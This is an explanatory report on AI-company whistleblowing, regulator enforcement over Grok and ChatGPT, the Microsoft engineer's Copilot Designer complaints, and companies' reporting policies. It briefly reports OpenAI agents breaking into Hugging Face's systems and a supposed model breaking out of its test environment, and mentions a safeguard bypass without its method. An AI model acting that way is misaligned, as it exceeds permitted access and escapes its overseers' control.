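# Employee Reports of AI Safety Concerns to Regulators, and Developer Accountability for Generative Products

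## Who reports, to whom, and what a developer can be held to

A generative product is software that produces text, images, audio or video at a user's request. Examples include Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's companies offer on the social platform X, and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The people who build, test and support such products often learn of a dangerous fault before anyone outside the company. Some tell only a manager, while others write to a regulator, a legislator or a newspaper.

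Employment law governs what a company may do to an employee who reports a concern. Consumer protection law, personal injury law and a few new AI statutes govern what a regulator or court can require of the company. Because these laws are separate, a warning may expose a real fault in a product and still leave the employee without protection.

### What employees can see

Developers usually test a product by deliberately attacking it, which is called red-teaming. Testers write requests that a malicious or vulnerable user might make, then count how often the product gives a harmful answer. Outsiders rarely see this failure rate.

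The public learned the results of Meta's internal red-teaming of a chatbot only because New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified about the tests, which were described in a report dated 6 June 2025. According to *Meta shares truth about troubled AI chatbot*, the chatbot failed 66.8% of the time on child sexual exploitation scenarios and 54.8% of the time on prompts about suicide and self-harm. Meta said that it halted the product's release after seeing the results.

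Employees also know who decided to launch a product and who objected. In the same case, the state filed internal Meta documents about chatbot companions. According to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, the filing alleges that safety staff warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved minors' access to them. Meta says the state's account is inaccurate and selective.

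User complaints come in after launch and can reveal problems that the tests missed. An employee who reads all the complaints knows how common a problem is, while a parent who writes to the support desk knows of only one bad conversation.

Companies can be slow to tell outsiders about serious incidents, too. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. All three advocate for AI whistleblowers, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has conceded about such delays that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked."

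Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, with only weak obligations to share it with governments. An outside index from 2024, cited in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), gives them some support. It scored 14 major developers on what they make public, and the average was 31% for measures that reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use. The scores predate some of the disclosure laws now in force, so they may understate what companies publish today.

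### From an internal report to retaliation

In a hypothetical case, a tester works for a company that sells a homework chatbot to teenagers. The company promises on its website that the chatbot never describes methods of self-harm, but in her tests it does so in about one in twelve long conversations.

She writes to her manager and then to the company's safety team. Each message is an *internal report*, a safety concern that an employee raises with a manager, a hotline, a safety team or the company's board. Nothing changes, so she sends her results to the state attorney general. That is an *external report*, which goes to a regulator, attorney general, legislator or other body outside the company. Giving the same results to a newspaper or posting them online would be a *public disclosure*.

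A *protected disclosure* is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the employee. Whether any of her messages qualifies depends on which statute applies, what she reported and whom she told. The law usually protects disclosure to the press least. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most powerful models, employees may go to the attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over them at the company or an authorized investigator, but the list does not include newspapers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025).

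Under many whistleblower laws, the tester needs only a *reasonable belief*, so she keeps her protection if she had good grounds when she spoke, even if she later proves mistaken. The European Union's general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, similarly requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time of reporting. She would not lose protection merely because a hidden bug in the test script had inflated her one-in-twelve figure.

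*Retaliation* is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, or other harm that an employer does to an employee because of a report. The EU definition also covers omissions, so withholding a promotion can count. Suppose the company moves the tester to another team and lets her stock grant lapse. She would have to connect those decisions to her report, and the company will probably give another reason for them.

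Real disputes raise the same question of motive. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and resulted from sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She denies the allegation.

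A company and its employees may also disagree about whether a disclosure was a report or a leak. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." Koch and his co-authors write that the three reject this and say they dealt with outside parties only as their jobs required.

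### Product harm and catastrophic risk

The tester is worried about *product harm*, the injury that a product in use causes to its users or to the people it depicts. Examples include a chatbot that encourages self-harm and an image generator that makes fake nude images of real people. Such harm usually has identifiable victims, and laws much older than generative AI often cover it. For instance, a company that misdescribes a chatbot to parents can break the same rules as one that misdescribes a car seat.

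*Catastrophic risk* refers to harm that a powerful model could cause on a very large scale, and it is often raised before any harm has happened. Through SB 53, California (2025) defined it in its labor code as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a kind the statute lists. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, raised such a concern before the New York City Council in October 2026. According to AFP's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026), Coxon warned that leading companies do not know how to keep AI systems from pursuing objectives their developers never assigned.

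Because of this threshold, the California definition oddly excludes a chatbot that has talked several teenagers into hurting themselves, yet it can cover a model that has hurt nobody if its developer has good reason to foresee a disaster.

Older whistleblower law also leaves a gap for catastrophic risk, because much of it protects only people who report that someone has broken a rule. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be clearly risky yet violate no existing law. Hilton and the other signers of the 2024 letter likewise complained that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

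Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who, before the Hugging Face breach, had seen that the model might break out of its test environment and had warned a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current US law would have protected that person. A reasonable-belief standard does not solve the problem if the statute requires a reasonable belief *in a violation*, because the employee may be right about the danger and still cannot name the law that the company would be breaking.

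Some statutes instead protect warnings of a *substantial and specific danger* to the public, even if no one has broken the law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act does this but covers only government employees. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to extend the test to AI companies. Courts could find it harder to judge a forecast of danger, which experts may dispute, than an alleged violation, which they can check against the text of a rule. A broader right to report also puts more of companies' legitimate secrets at risk, but neither objection helps an employee who has to decide this week whether to send the message.

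The employee can sometimes find a legal breach by looking for a false statement. An internal safety policy may have no legal force of its own. But if the company tells customers it follows the policy and then ignores it, the statement may be deceptive, and several US authorities can pursue deception.

### Who can receive a report in the United States

No single office takes in concerns about AI. Four recipients matter most, and each has different grounds for acting.

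| Recipient | What it can act on | The homework chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive practices, which federal consumer protection law forbids | The false promise on the website |
| State attorney general | Breaches of state law, including the state's own consumer protection statute | The same promise, if it reached the state's residents |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | False or misleading statements to investors, and other breaches of securities law | Only what the company told investors about its safeguards |
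| Congress | Any subject on which it can legislate, through hearings, demands for documents and new laws | The whole matter, with no need for a breach, but also no power to fine the company |

The choice of where to report affects the employee as well as the company, because a statute may protect a report to one of these bodies but not to another. Financial rewards can also differ. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines their tips contributed to, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

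These recipients are poorly placed to act on a warning about catastrophic risk. The FTC looks at how companies treat consumers and the SEC at what they tell investors, and an unreleased model may have affected neither group. Congress can hear the warning, but it would generally have to pass a law before anyone could order the developer to stop.

### How a developer answers for its product

**Public enforcement** means that a regulator or attorney general investigates a company and, if necessary, takes it to court. State attorneys general are doing a good deal of this. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over sexualised images that users made with Grok. According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards, marketed a "spicy mode" and misled consumers about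 the protections in place. The state is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, an order against further violations and the surrender of any gains. SpaceX Super Intelligence, which develops Grok, says that such material has no place in its products and that it promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

Six days earlier, Oregon had sued OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion. The state alleges that the company misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing it lacked adequate guardrails, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately comment. After eight other states sued in October, it said it would keep working with experts and build more safeguards, and pointed to its existing parental controls.

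Oregon and Virginia both allege that a company's public statements didn't match what it knew or did. Yet much of their evidence seems to come from outside the companies. Rankin notes that the Grok complaints draw heavily on investigative journalism, and Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told OPB that the OpenAI suit arose from incidents across the country. Journalists can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer, but it is harder to prove that the company knew it would. An employee's test log or email could help prove this. Knowledge may also affect the penalty, since the one Virginia seeks applies to willful violations.

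**Private lawsuits** come from people harmed by a product, or from their families, who usually seek compensation. They may argue that the developer designed the product carelessly or failed to warn of a danger it knew about. The parents of a teenager harmed by the homework chatbot could sue even if no regulator took an interest. The tester's retaliation claim would be a separate case about her job, and she might win it even if the chatbot had never hurt anyone.

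**Duties to publish or report** apply whether or not anyone has suffered harm. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A California State Assembly analysis, written before the bill passed, also describes incident reports due within 15 days. Companies write these reports themselves, which is a weakness. Bommasani and colleagues argue for "trust but verify", with whistleblower protection as one means of verification, because an employee may be able to tell when a report leaves something out.

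### When one company builds the model and another sells the product

*Developer* can mean the company that trains the underlying model or a company that licenses that model, adds its own instructions and filters, and sells the result under its own name. Bommasani and colleagues observe that users may not know which model an application runs on. Microsoft's Copilot Designer, the image generator that a Microsoft engineer reported to the FTC, ran on an OpenAI model. The companies behind Grok are related, and the two states have sued the parent company SpaceX, the AI subsidiary and the platform X together.

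A fault can start with either company. The model may have learned from its training data to produce abusive images, in which case other products built on it may have the same problem. Or the fault may be in the product's settings. Virginia's complaint cites Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its answers. The prompt allegedly included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "girl" do not necessarily mean a minor.

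Suppose the homework company licenses its model from a larger firm. The homework company made the promise on the website, so a deception claim would start with that company. An injury claim might name both firms. SB 53 regulates the developers of the most powerful models, so its reporting duties could fall on the larger firm but not on a company that only licenses the model. The tester has reported to her own employer, which can add a filter or withdraw the chatbot but probably cannot retrain the model. The larger firm could retrain it, but may never see her results unless someone passes them on.

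## The Microsoft engineer who took an image generator to the Federal Trade Commission

Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, spent the winter of 2023–24 warning that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, was unsafe for the public and especially for children. He raised his concerns first with his managers and finally with the chair of the FTC. His fullest account is *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), a letter to Microsoft's board with several of his earlier letters attached. Most of the known details come from Jones, while Microsoft's account comes mainly from short statements to reporters.

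Copilot Designer, previously called Bing Image Creator, ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Jones had not helped build the product. His job involved AI products for Microsoft's retail customers, according to O'Brien's Associated Press article *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reports that he tested the image generator in his spare time.

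### What the tests found

Jones started testing in November 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Around the beginning of December, he found a way past the safeguards meant to stop DALL-E 3 from making harmful images. He wrote that anyone who used this bypass could create disturbing, violent pictures.

He also found that Copilot Designer could produce harmful images without any bypass. When he typed only "car accident", it sometimes added a sexualised woman, in one picture kneeling in front of the car in her underwear. The prompt "pro-choice" produced demons feasting on infants, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. Jones told the FTC that other images showed underage drinking and drug use, political bias, conspiracy theories and misused trademarks. In a post to colleagues, he wrote that Copilot Designer was fairly good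 at catching widespread gun violence and blood, but would still draw endless teenagers with realistic assault rifles if asked.

Others got similar results. Engadget reports that CNBC journalists recreated nearly every scenario Jones described, using the standard version of the product. Avram Piltch, an editor at Tom's Hardware, ran tests for the opinion piece *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* and found that the phrase "Jewish boss" repeatedly returned antisemitic stereotypes.

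It is less clear how often the product failed. Jones gave the board an archive of more than 200 worrying images, but he does not say in his letters how many prompts he needed to collect them. Meta's red-teaming of its chatbot, by contrast, produced a failure rate for each type of harm. Although an archive can prove that a fault exists, a regulator would need a failure rate to judge how likely a child is to encounter it.

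Jones argued that both companies knew about the sexualised images before he did. He quoted the DALL-E 3 system card of 3 October 2023, in which OpenAI described the model's tests and known limits. OpenAI acknowledged there that harmless prompts could occasionally lead to suggestive images, particularly of women. The passage is about an early version of the model, so it shows that OpenAI knew of the tendency but not that either company knew it persisted in Copilot Designer. Jones's own reports are better evidence of what Microsoft knew by early 2024.

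### The first reports and the deleted letter

On 1 December 2023, Jones reported the bypass to his managers. They told him to file it in Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents, and he did. He got an answer the same day, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt*, which first reported the dispute. The responder wrote that the team watched for cyber threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, and that the problem Jones had reported did not seem to affect either. The responder suggested that he send feedback through OpenAI's website and ended the message, "I am proceeding with case closure."

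Jones submitted the details to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing back. Five days later he published an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He wrote that the bypass still worked that morning, and he urged the board to suspend DALL-E 3 in OpenAI's own products and in the service through which other companies use it. He also wanted OpenAI to review the model's whole development, starting with the removal of harmful material from its training data, because he did not think filters added after training could make a dangerous model safe.

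Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board, so Jones told his managers about the post. His manager soon contacted him and said that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete it immediately and would email its reasons later. He reluctantly complied. He says that he asked for the explanation repeatedly over the following month but never received it, and that he never learned whether Microsoft had passed the letter to OpenAI's board.

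The closest Microsoft came to a public explanation was a statement to GeekWire in January. The company said it had recommended its internal channels so that it could "appropriately validate and test his concerns before escalating it publicly." Such a request can be reasonable, because publicity about an unrepaired security flaw may encourage people to look for it. However, Jones's letter did not explain how the bypass worked, and by then he had already tried the internal channel.

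### Congress and the companies' denials

In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media linked them to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's image generator, among other tools. Jones called this an example of the abuse he had worried about, though he did not show that anyone had used his bypass to make the images.

On 30 January he wrote to Washington state's two senators, Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, to Representative Adam Smith and to the state's attorney general, Bob Ferguson. He asked them to look into DALL-E 3, similar image generators and how the companies behind them handled risk. He proposed a government system for reporting and tracking AI risks, with assurances that employees could use it without fear of retaliation. He now also accused Microsoft of trying to silence him.

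Both companies replied through GeekWire. Microsoft said it had investigated his report and confirmed that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image generation products. It added that a senior product leader had shared his feedback with OpenAI. OpenAI said it had investigated the report as soon as it received it and also found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. It listed its existing protections, including filtering the most explicit material out of DALL-E 3's training data and checking images before users saw them.

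These statements contradict Jones's claim about the bypass. Neither company published its tests with the statements, and Jones left his method out of his public letters, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The denials also do not address his other complaint, that the product added sexualised women to pictures of car crashes. A user who types "car accident" is not trying to get past a filter, so this complaint would stand even if Microsoft were right about the bypass.

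Jones answered Microsoft the same evening by sending GeekWire the text of the reply that had closed his case. He said nobody from the company had yet contacted him to discuss his concerns.

In February he met staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. He also kept raising the problems inside Microsoft. On 14 February he posted on an internal forum for communicating with senior leaders, asking the company to take Copilot Designer down temporarily while it fixed them. By his count the post received more than 70,000 views. He also reported images to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and met the senior managers in charge of the product. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had arranged meetings between Jones and staff working on responsible AI, according to *Shane Jones*, an undated case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports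 insiders at AI companies. But Microsoft kept selling the product without making the changes he wanted.

### The letters of 6 March 2024

On 6 March Jones wrote to Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, and to the committee of Microsoft's board that deals with environmental, social and public policy. By this point he had four main requests:

- **Withdrawal.** Microsoft should remove Copilot Designer from public use until it had better safeguards.
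- **Disclosures.** If Microsoft would not withdraw the product, it should at least warn users about the images it could produce.
- **A changed age rating.** The Android app was rated "E for Everyone", and Jones wanted "Mature 17+".
- **An independent review.** The board should have someone examine how Microsoft handles reports of AI incidents and trains staff to deal with them.

He had already made the first three requests to Microsoft's management, which he says refused to withdraw the image generator and then failed to make the smaller changes. He asked the board for the review. He also asked it to investigate whether the legal department had interfered with OpenAI's directors by having his letter removed, and why managers kept marketing AI products without disclosing known risks.

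In his letter to Khan, Jones wrote that Microsoft was promoting Copilot with the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." and presenting Copilot Designer as safe for children of any age, while people inside the company were "well aware of systemic issues". Such a gap between public claims and private knowledge could support a case for deception, although the FTC would have to apply its own legal test.

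Jones asked the FTC to help educate the public about the product's risks, especially parents and teachers who might recommend it for schoolwork. He also hoped that the agency would work with companies on clearer disclosures, and he offered to give its staff more details. He did not ask it to investigate or bring a case, so the headline on Piltch's article, in which Jones "begs" the FTC to stop the image generator, overstates his request.

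Jones also posted the FTC letter on LinkedIn, according to CNN's *A Microsoft employee warns*. This made the letter both a report to a regulator and a public disclosure, and the law might have protected him only for the report.

Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated their testing of its technology. It again pointed to its internal reporting channels. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Star, *Microsoft staffer warns regulators about harmful AI content* (2024).

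### What followed

Microsoft changed the product within two days. By 8 March, Copilot Designer was blocking the prompts "pro-choice", "pro-life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), according to CNBC tests reported in Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts*. Users who tried them saw a warning that repeated violations could lead to suspension. The product now also refused to draw children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, according to The Decoder.

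Microsoft said only that it was continuously monitoring the system and strengthening its filters. The timing suggests that publicity contributed to the changes, because Jones had reported the "pro-choice" and assault-rifle images internally three weeks earlier. It does not show whether the FTC letter also contributed, since the letters and CNBC's story came out on the same day.

The changes were also narrow, because blocking a phrase leaves the model just as likely to add harmful content to images made from other prompts. CNBC found that "car accident", the main example in Jones's letter to the FTC, was still allowed and could produce bodies with "mutated faces". The product would also still draw Elsa from Disney's *Frozen* in front of wrecked buildings.

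The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter and declined to comment further. As of December 2026, there is no publicly known FTC action over Copilot Designer or later agency statement about Jones's report. AIWI found no public information on whether the FTC or Microsoft's board had acted on his requests, and notes that Microsoft never withdrew the product in response to his warnings.

The FTC did act against other AI companies in those years. In September 2024 it announced cases involving fake reviews, a service sold as an "AI Lawyer" and schemes that promised income from online shops. According to a list of its AI work published in January 2025 (FTC, 2025), it also referred a complaint to the Justice Department about the alleged risks to young users of My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. So the agency was willing to look at harm to young people from a generative product.

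The FTC has been investigating Microsoft since November 2024 and sent it new demands for information in June 2026. The industry website Tech Jacks Solutions describes the investigation as a competition case about how Microsoft bundles Copilot with its other software, and no public information connects it to Jones.

According to AIWI, Jones still works at Microsoft and still tests AI products in his spare time. OpenAI eventually met with him to discuss his concerns, and later thanked him publicly for finding another flaw in its image safeguards. In January 2024, he had told GeekWire that he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection if he needed it. AIWI does not know of him receiving any legal support, and because he kept his job, the case never tested whether employment law would have protected him from dismissal.

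### Where the report could have gone further

Microsoft and OpenAI shared responsibility. Microsoft sent Jones to OpenAI because his report concerned an OpenAI model. That made some sense for the bypass, since OpenAI could fix the model for everyone who used it. But Jones told O'Brien that, although the "core issue" was in DALL-E 3, people who made images through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful results because OpenAI had put different safeguards in place there. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem without waiting for OpenAI. Microsoft also controlled the age rating and the warnings.

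The team behind Report It Now looked for attacks on Microsoft's systems, so the channel was not built for complaints about an image generator making disturbing pictures. The Office of Responsible AI was a more natural place to report. But according to Jones, its email address reached only five employees, and people who wrote to it got no tracking number or promised response time. He says a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product's managers. Jones also claimed that users were sending the Copilot team more than 1,000 complaints a day and that it lacked the staff to investigate them properly. Microsoft calls its channels "robust" but has not addressed these details in its published replies. If Jones had received a case number and the name of someone responsible for the product, Microsoft might have made the March changes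 in December, before he had reason to write to Congress.

Microsoft's lawyers had Jones delete a LinkedIn letter appealing to the directors who could have suspended DALL-E 3, and their demand prompted further letters. If Microsoft was worried about publicity, it could have forwarded the letter to those directors privately and told Jones that it had done so. Instead, the unexplained demand gave him a second grievance, which features prominently in the letters to Congress and Microsoft's board and probably helped to spread the story.

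The FTC declined to comment on what it would do. Agencies often keep inquiries confidential, so this does not prove that nobody followed up. Its staff could have asked Jones for the 200 images, or asked Microsoft for its complaint records and the tests behind its denial. Those records would have helped show how often harmless prompts went wrong and what Microsoft knew when it advertised the product to everyone. There is no public sign that the agency requested any of them.

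## How AI companies take in concerns from their own staff

Shane Jones's first report went to a Microsoft team that was not set up to handle it. A company can avoid this by deciding in advance which concerns its channel takes, who receives them and what the reporter will hear back. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026 covers much of this (OpenAI, 2026). According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), no other leading AI company had published as comprehensive a whistleblowing policy by then.

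### Who may report to OpenAI, and about what

OpenAI's policy applies to employees, interns, agents and the "extended workforce", which includes people who work for OpenAI but are employed by another company. OpenAI asks these outside workers to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate", but a staffing firm that depends on OpenAI's business may be reluctant to pass on such reports. This request covers only misconduct, so a contractor worried about a model's safety can apparently go straight to OpenAI.

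Former employees have weaker protection. The general definition leaves them out, although an appendix for the European Union extends the protections to them and to job applicants. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). When OpenAI answered a survey for the index, it also left former employees off the list of people it protects from retaliation, while Anthropic included them.

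OpenAI divides concerns into two kinds. *Misconduct* is behaviour that breaks a law or company policy, or creates a workplace health and safety risk. An *AI safety concern* is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could harm customers, third parties or society. If the homework chatbot tester worked at OpenAI, she could raise a safety concern without naming a law, because OpenAI gives harmful outputs and insufficient safeguards as examples. She would need only a reasonable belief that the problem deserved more attention.

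The same facts can sometimes qualify as both misconduct and a safety concern. OpenAI counts an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct, while a careless breach seems to be only a safety concern. OpenAI handles the two kinds of report differently.

### What OpenAI does with a report

An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or the company's security investigators. Employees can also report, anonymously if they wish, through the Integrity Line, an externally hosted service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigator, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams.

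At OpenAI, the investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and works out whether anyone broke a rule. The findings then go to "the appropriate manager", who decides with the investigator on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious. The reporter gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, OpenAI may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

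OpenAI prefers to handle safety concerns in research discussions and launch reviews, because it thinks judging them takes a lot of context. An employee who is uncomfortable with that, or who has tried it without success, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults subject-matter experts.

Compliance's stated goal is to find out whether the right people are making the safety decision, or have made it, with sufficient information, rather than to decide for itself whether the product is safe. It can stop there if they are, and otherwise can take the matter to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the procedure for misconduct, so people who raise safety concerns get no deadline, though they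 are promised notice when the review is over.

The procedure is much better at correcting ignorance than at correcting bad judgment. Suppose the tester reports her one-in-twelve failure rate. If the executive in charge of the launch had never seen that figure, Compliance could pass it on, which might stop the launch. But if the executive knew the figure and launched anyway, Compliance could close the case even though no one disputed the tester's result.

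AIWI found no appeals process in OpenAI's policy and no way for staff who are dissatisfied with the handling of their report to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. Support from the Safety Advisory Group might not settle the matter either. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI's leadership can override the group, and it wants the company to remove that power.

OpenAI warns staff that people can disagree about safety in good faith and that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction. This is reasonable, since a company could hardly release anything if every tester had a veto. But OpenAI could let employees take serious concerns to the board committee, which would still make the decision.

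### Confidentiality and outside reports

OpenAI promises to share a report only with the few people who need to know. It says it cannot access the Integrity Line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter, and that investigators can send questions through the line without learning who is answering. In the EU, OpenAI also promises not to reveal a reporter's identity to anyone except authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires it. The policy does not contain this promise for employees elsewhere.

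Under OpenAI's policy, staff may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. The policy names Congress, the SEC and the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline, among others. It does not name the FTC, which Jones wrote to, but its general wording covers any agency that enforces laws or regulations.

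OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, "including media leaks", as misconduct. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and that its confidentiality agreements still forbid revealing trade secrets, subject to the right to make protected disclosures. The EU appendix states that the law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

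OpenAI described its policy more generously in a Future of Life Institute survey. Asked whether the policy protects disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail, OpenAI chose "Full" but mentioned only government agencies in its accompanying note. An employee who relied on that answer and gave a journalist a confidential document could find that OpenAI considered this a leak.

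### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The first published version of OpenAI's policy on staff concerns (OpenAI, 2024) was three pages long and listed Legal as the contact for questions. Unless a complaint about a product launch or research plan alleged misconduct, OpenAI treated it as a disagreement over a business decision and referred it to the team responsible for that decision. It offered feedback case by case, and only to people who had given their names.

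AIWI reviewed that version with outside experts and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. It judges that the 2026 policy significantly or partly addresses eight of them, including three of the five it had called critical. AIWI welcomes the central role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety concerns, and the new deadlines. It does not mention that the deadlines apply only to misconduct. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before receiving the recommendations, so it is unclear how much they influenced the policy.

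According to AIWI, several problems remain:

- OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and senior executives.
- It has no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders.
- It does not commit to the monthly progress updates that California's SB 53 requires for some reports.
- It does not make clear whether an employee could enforce its promises in court.

The last of these may be the most serious. Most US technology companies employ people "at will", which generally lets them dismiss someone without giving a reason. AIWI says an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless the company says so explicitly and does not disclaim it in the employment contract. An employee whom OpenAI fired after they reported a concern might therefore have to rely on a statute, even if the company's policy prohibits retaliation.

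OpenAI also removed two passages from the 2024 version. One banned staff from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously. The new version gives more technical detail about anonymity but does not repeat the ban. The other passage asked people not to conduct their own review or investigation. Its removal helps testers, whose only evidence of a fault may be tests they ran themselves.

### What the other companies have published

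In July 2025 AIWI started a campaign called Publish Your Policies, supported by more than 35 signatories, including academics and former AI company employees. The campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, argues that staff and job applicants need to see a reporting policy before they can judge whether to trust it. AIWI also argues that companies lose nothing by publishing, since reporting procedures contain no trade secrets. The chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken already publish theirs.

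The campaign sorts companies by how much they disclose. At Level 0, a company reveals little beyond the existence of a policy. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how its reporting system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation.

Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but he would not name the company. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

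The Future of Life Institute scores the quality of each company's policy from 0 to 10. It uses 29 indicators, drawn partly from international standards and EU law, and gives 0 where it finds no information. The scores below come from the July 2026 index, which does not grade Microsoft.

| Company | What the public can see | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 5.7 |
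| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | The full Raising Concerns Policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | A short statement about employees' protections | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | Annual whistleblowing statistics | Not graded |

Google DeepMind has not published a dedicated policy, but it scores higher than OpenAI because the Institute also counts companies' survey answers. The scores are therefore partly based on claims that outsiders cannot check.

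Anthropic's published policy is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The published policy would usually not cover a harmful answer from a consumer chatbot. Anthropic says a separate internal policy covers violations of law and of other company rules, but it has not published that policy.

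According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic uses an outside service, NAVEX, for anonymous reports. In the version of the reporting policy that AIWI reviewed, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. Reports about Kaplan went to Anthropic's president. The officer understands the rules, but a report that the company has broken its scaling policy may also be a criticism of the officer, who is in charge of that policy. Anthropic revised the reporting policy in February 2026, adding reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

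Google DeepMind described fuller procedures in an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. It also said staff may go to its leadership or to regulators if it misses a deadline. Google's public code of conduct tells employees where to take concerns and forbids retaliation.

Meta makes its whistleblower policy available to staff and summarises it in its code of conduct. It is also developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic risks. Employees will be able to report anonymously, but all reports will ultimately go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer leads the work that employees might raise concerns about.

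xAI, which developed Grok, has said that its employees can take "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies. In the earlier survey, it said that its unpublished policy covers violations of law and regulation. It did not select safety concerns that break no rule, or even breaches of its own safety framework. It also said that it had no deadlines for handling reports.

### Whether the channels work

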